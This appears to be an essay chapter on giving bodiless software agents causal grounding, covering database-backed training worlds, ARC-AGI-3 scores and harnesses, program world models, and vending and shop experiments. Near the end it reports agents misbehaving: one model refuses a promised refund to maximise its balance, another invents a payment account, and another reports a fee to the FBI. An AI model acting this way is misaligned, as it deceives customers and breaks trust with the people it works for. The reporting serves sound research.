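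Self-production might not be enough for feeling, either. Bacteria produce themselves, and Jaeger and colleagues say that an organism can have goals without being aware of anything. A machine could therefore have a lot to lose by spilling the tea and still not mind the way the carer would. Man and Damasio hope that self-maintaining machines would help researchers investigate feeling, but there is no agreed test for whether such a machine felt anything.

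## Building grounding for software agents without bodies

A carer who spills a patient's tea doesn't have to record the spill, because the tea stays on the floor whether or not she remembers it. She caused the spill by tilting the mug, and no excuse can change that. She can look at the floor to check how much she spilled. Before she picked up the mug, she already wanted the patient to get her medicine.

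She therefore has four things that a software agent may lack: a lasting state outside her head, actions with real consequences, feedback she can check, and a source of value. If designers can supply all four, an agent might have the contact with causes that a body provides without having one. Ordinary computers already supply some of this, since a deleted file stays deleted. But an agent may need thousands of attempts to learn, and no hospital would let it practise on real medicine orders.

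### Worlds with a database behind them

A language model could simulate the hospital. The agent orders two boxes of a medicine, and the model replies that the order has gone through. Ten steps later, the agent asks how many boxes are in stock, and the model may make up a number that doesn't reflect the order.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write worlds as code rather than simulate them itself. From the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 produced 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. It then designed a database for each scenario, filled it with sample records and wrote tools that let an agent read and change them. If the agent orders two boxes, the database keeps the new stock figure. For each task, GPT-5 also wrote a program that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A typical world has 18 tables,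 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of the language model Qwen3 in 526 of these worlds. An attempt earned 1 point if it completed the task and 0.1 if it partly completed it. A second language model judged each attempt from the agent's transcript and the checking program's findings. The table shows how the eight-billion-parameter version did on two outside tests. BFCLv3 tests whether a model uses software tools correctly, and in τ²-bench the model serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

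| Training | BFCLv3 score | τ²-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.8 | 26.4% |
| Worlds played by a language model | 52.5 | 31.3% |
| Database worlds, judge reads only the transcript | 55.5 | 26.4% |
| Database worlds, only the program checks | 60.0 | 29.6% |
| Database worlds, judge reads both | 65.9 | 33.5% |

Even with a lasting state, the model hardly improved when the judge saw only what the agent had said and done. It improved most when the reward also depended on what had happened to the database, much as the model in the door game improved when it saw what was behind the door. Using the program alone worked less well than combining it with the judge, perhaps because faults in the worlds sometimes led the program to the wrong verdict. The combination also did best with the other two sizes of model, though at 14 billion parameters, training in worlds simulated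 by a language model came within 2.5 points of it on BFCLv3.

Most of the improvement was on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the eight-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on tasks that need few tool calls but only one point on those that need the most. The training seems to have improved its reliability with tools more than its ability to follow a long chain of changes.

The reward also taught the model to act when it shouldn't, which a hospital would not want. The scoring penalised badly formed tool calls and gave no credit for declining to act. The model's score fell from 76 to 71 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests, among other things, whether a model refrains from using a tool when none is suitable.

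### A game without instructions

In these worlds, the agent receives a task and a description of every tool. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) provides neither, to test whether an agent can discover the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar world.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, and it sees the new grid after each action. It learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. In the game FT09, described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles specify which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The agent has to discover this rule by clicking on cells.

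The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)².

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matched the human on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

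The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Official scores come from 55 other games that the foundation keeps private.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the release in March 2026, scored 0.50% on those, according to the April version of the foundation's paper. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the same standard conditions.

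A causal world model must predict both the effects of an agent's actions and the changes that happen without them. ARC-AGI-3 tests the first ability more thoroughly than the second. An agent can find the rules only by acting, so it has to predict what its actions will do. But nothing in the games changes while the agent thinks. Even the patrolling guards in some games move only when the agent takes its turn, whereas tea cools whether or not anyone does anything.

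### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can keep its world model as a program outside its neural network. Suppose it presses a key in a game and a blue square moves one cell to the right. It writes a rule that the key adds one to the square's position. On the third press, the square is next to a grey cell and doesn't move. The agent changes the rule so that the square moves unless a grey cell is in the way, then runs the new program on all its earlier observations to check that it still predicts them correctly. Once the program has stopped making mistakes, the agent can use it to try hundreds of sequences of moves without using any actions in the game, then play only the best one.

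Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that works this way. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with their harness. It scored 13% on the same games with the foundation's own harness.

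That is a very large difference for an unchanged network, but the foundation has not verified the result. When a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. To show how little a score on them proves, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% by replaying people's solutions. DreamTeam, another system that builds and revises an executable world model, scored 38% on the public games in May, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

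GPT-6 Astra wrote such programs itself when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding a route, then added one for combat and one for patrol movements. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. The agent revised its own model when predictions failed, at least in this one small game, and Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that do this.

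A world model like this is a program anyone can read, so no probe is needed to find it. It predicts the effects of actions the agent hasn't tried, and the agent corrects it through its own interventions. The method suits these games because they are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction can refute a rule. In a kitchen, someone may walk slowly and still spill the tea once in fifty trips. A program for the kitchen would have to include probabilities, and the agent would need many trips to estimate them.

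### Starting with objects

Designers can build in the knowledge that the world contains objects instead of leaving an agent to discover it. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent for simple video games that starts with assumptions about objects and how they interact. The agent explains what it sees with simple statistical components rather than a neural network, and adds more when the existing ones aren't enough. For example, an agent that had only seen balls fall might add a component when it saw one bounce.

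AXIOM learned from raw pixels, with a limit of 10,000 steps of play, and learned more efficiently than the neural networks its developers compared it with. The Atari networks that Ostrovski and colleagues studied trained for 100 million steps, though on more complicated games. AXIOM's advantage in its developers' comparison supports the practical case for building some knowledge into agents. The chicks that searched for hidden objects apparently also hatched expecting objects to persist.

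Such an assumption helps only with things that behave like objects. Medicine dissolved in tea has no edges and doesn't move by itself. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether an agent would keep track of the medicine, because its games include only persistent objects, simple geometry and physics, and things that pursue goals.

### Keeping what the agent has found out

An agent that discovers a rule also has to remember it. OpenAI found that the foundation's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit leaves room for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, while people need about 50 actions for one level of the game VC33.

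OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The improvement fits Nayebi's memory theorem, because the cut-off can make histories that require different moves look the same to the agent.

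ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

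Since the model and the games were the same in both harnesses, Astra must have been able to work out the rules of nearly all the games, but in the standard harness it often failed to retain the information it needed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little reasoning to retain, so compaction may account for much of that difference. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction.

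The adapter manages the model's memory and doesn't supply the rules of the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. But the adapter's score can't be used to measure progress since July. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, but the like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

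Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in the adapter at the maximum setting. The people in the baseline had no scratch pad, so they had to remember what they had tried.

A score also doesn't show how a model was trained. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of invented games of the same kind. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their number code for colours when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping the test games private makes memorised answers unlikely, but a model could still have trained on similar games.

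A good memory also has to separate what the agent has observed from what it has guessed. Karten's *Continual Harness* rates each stored rule from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). These ratings could help prevent mistakes like the one about Maxwell's paper.

Keeping its full history in view may not be the best way for an agent to remember. It can forget how much medicine is in stock, for example, if it can check the database. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that keeps its history in an external log and looks up only the relevant parts. According to the research it cites, this approach used between a quarter and a sixth as many billed tokens as two rival harnesses with similar scores. Wang and colleagues' smallest model scored 64.5 on BFCLv3 when it trained and worked with only the last three turns in view, compared with 55.4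 when it had its full history.

### Variables that someone else chose

An agent can look something up only if the database contains it. *AgentMercury* (2026) notes that someone must specify what an executable world contains, how it starts and what rules it follows before an agent can interact with it. The newsletter writer neosimbionte says in *The Forecast Is Not the Weather* that anything the design omits "effectively does not exist". In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the language model created a table only if a task needed it. If no task mentioned allergies, no amount of experimenting would show the agent that a medicine had made someone ill.

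ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection. Lampinen and colleagues' network received a ready-made list of variables, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 receives coloured cells and must decide which of them form an object. In one game, Astra's notes recorded a "hub" and the lengths of several mechanisms that it could extend or retract, although nothing in the input labelled them. So an agent can choose useful variables for itself, but the game's designers had made sure that there were useful variables to find.

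On a real ward, an allergy makes a patient ill even if nobody has thought of it. An agent doesn't need a body to benefit from this advantage of the real world. A program that received the nurses' reports would learn of the reaction, as long as someone noticed it and wrote it down.

Invented worlds do omit things. Two language models examined 100 of Wang and colleagues' worlds, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. These bugs made 12% to 14% of tasks impossible. People who inspected the bugs attributed 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, the kind of case that designers fail to foresee. Even so, only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an error in the world itself.

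Using many worlds seems to reduce the harm. Training in ten worlds made the agent much worse, probably because it learned their peculiarities. Training in 100 improved it substantially, and training in 526 improved it further. An agent can't rely on a quirk that most of its worlds don't share. However, GPT-5 wrote all the worlds, so anything it tends to omit could be missing from every one.

neosimbionte suggests a compromise in which code keeps track of whatever must stay true, such as stock and permissions, while a language model writes the messages and supplies surprises. This might make the worlds less tidy without letting the stock figures drift. It is still only a proposal, and neosimbionte accepts that a simpler design might do just as well.

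### From puzzles to a shop

There is some evidence that learning in invented worlds carries over to real software. MCP-Universe tests models on working services for maps, finance and web searches. Training in invented worlds raised the success rate of Wang and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model on these tests from 6.7% to 11.2%, though it still failed almost nine tasks in ten.

Strategies that people design for particular games can fail to transfer to others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one specialised harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Astra's results are better evidence of general ability, because it had no such help and the games were private. But ARC Prize itself says that fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. A shop owner, for example, has to deal with late deliveries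 and customers who aren't fully honest, and there is no definite point at which the work is complete.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run can last more than 20 million tokens. The better models usually made a profit, yet every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery dates. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed goods had arrived before they had. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business. The simulation didn't allow this and kept charging the daily fee, which the model reported to the FBI as a crime.

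Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a longer memory might not have helped. The agent treated an assumption as a fact and built on it. A rating like Karten's might have prompted it to check the stock first.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and it lost money. It lost track of a fact when it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, it agreed that this made little sense and announced that it would end discounts. Within days it had lost track of its purpose and was offering them again.

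In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models and better records of its stock and customers. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money. The models changed too, so we can't credit the checks alone for the improvement. But the checks are a good example of grounding by design, because they made the agent consult something other than its own last message. They covered only what someone had thought to include. The agents were still ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee told them that American law bans trading in onion futures.

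Later models kept better track of a business, but this exposed a problem with their goals. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000, on average, over a simulated year in a newer version of Vending-Bench. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay because every dollar counted. The model had kept track of what it owed, but its goal gave no value to paying it. Making the agent's survival depend on its balance, as with a homeostatic reward, would only have given it another reason to keep the money.
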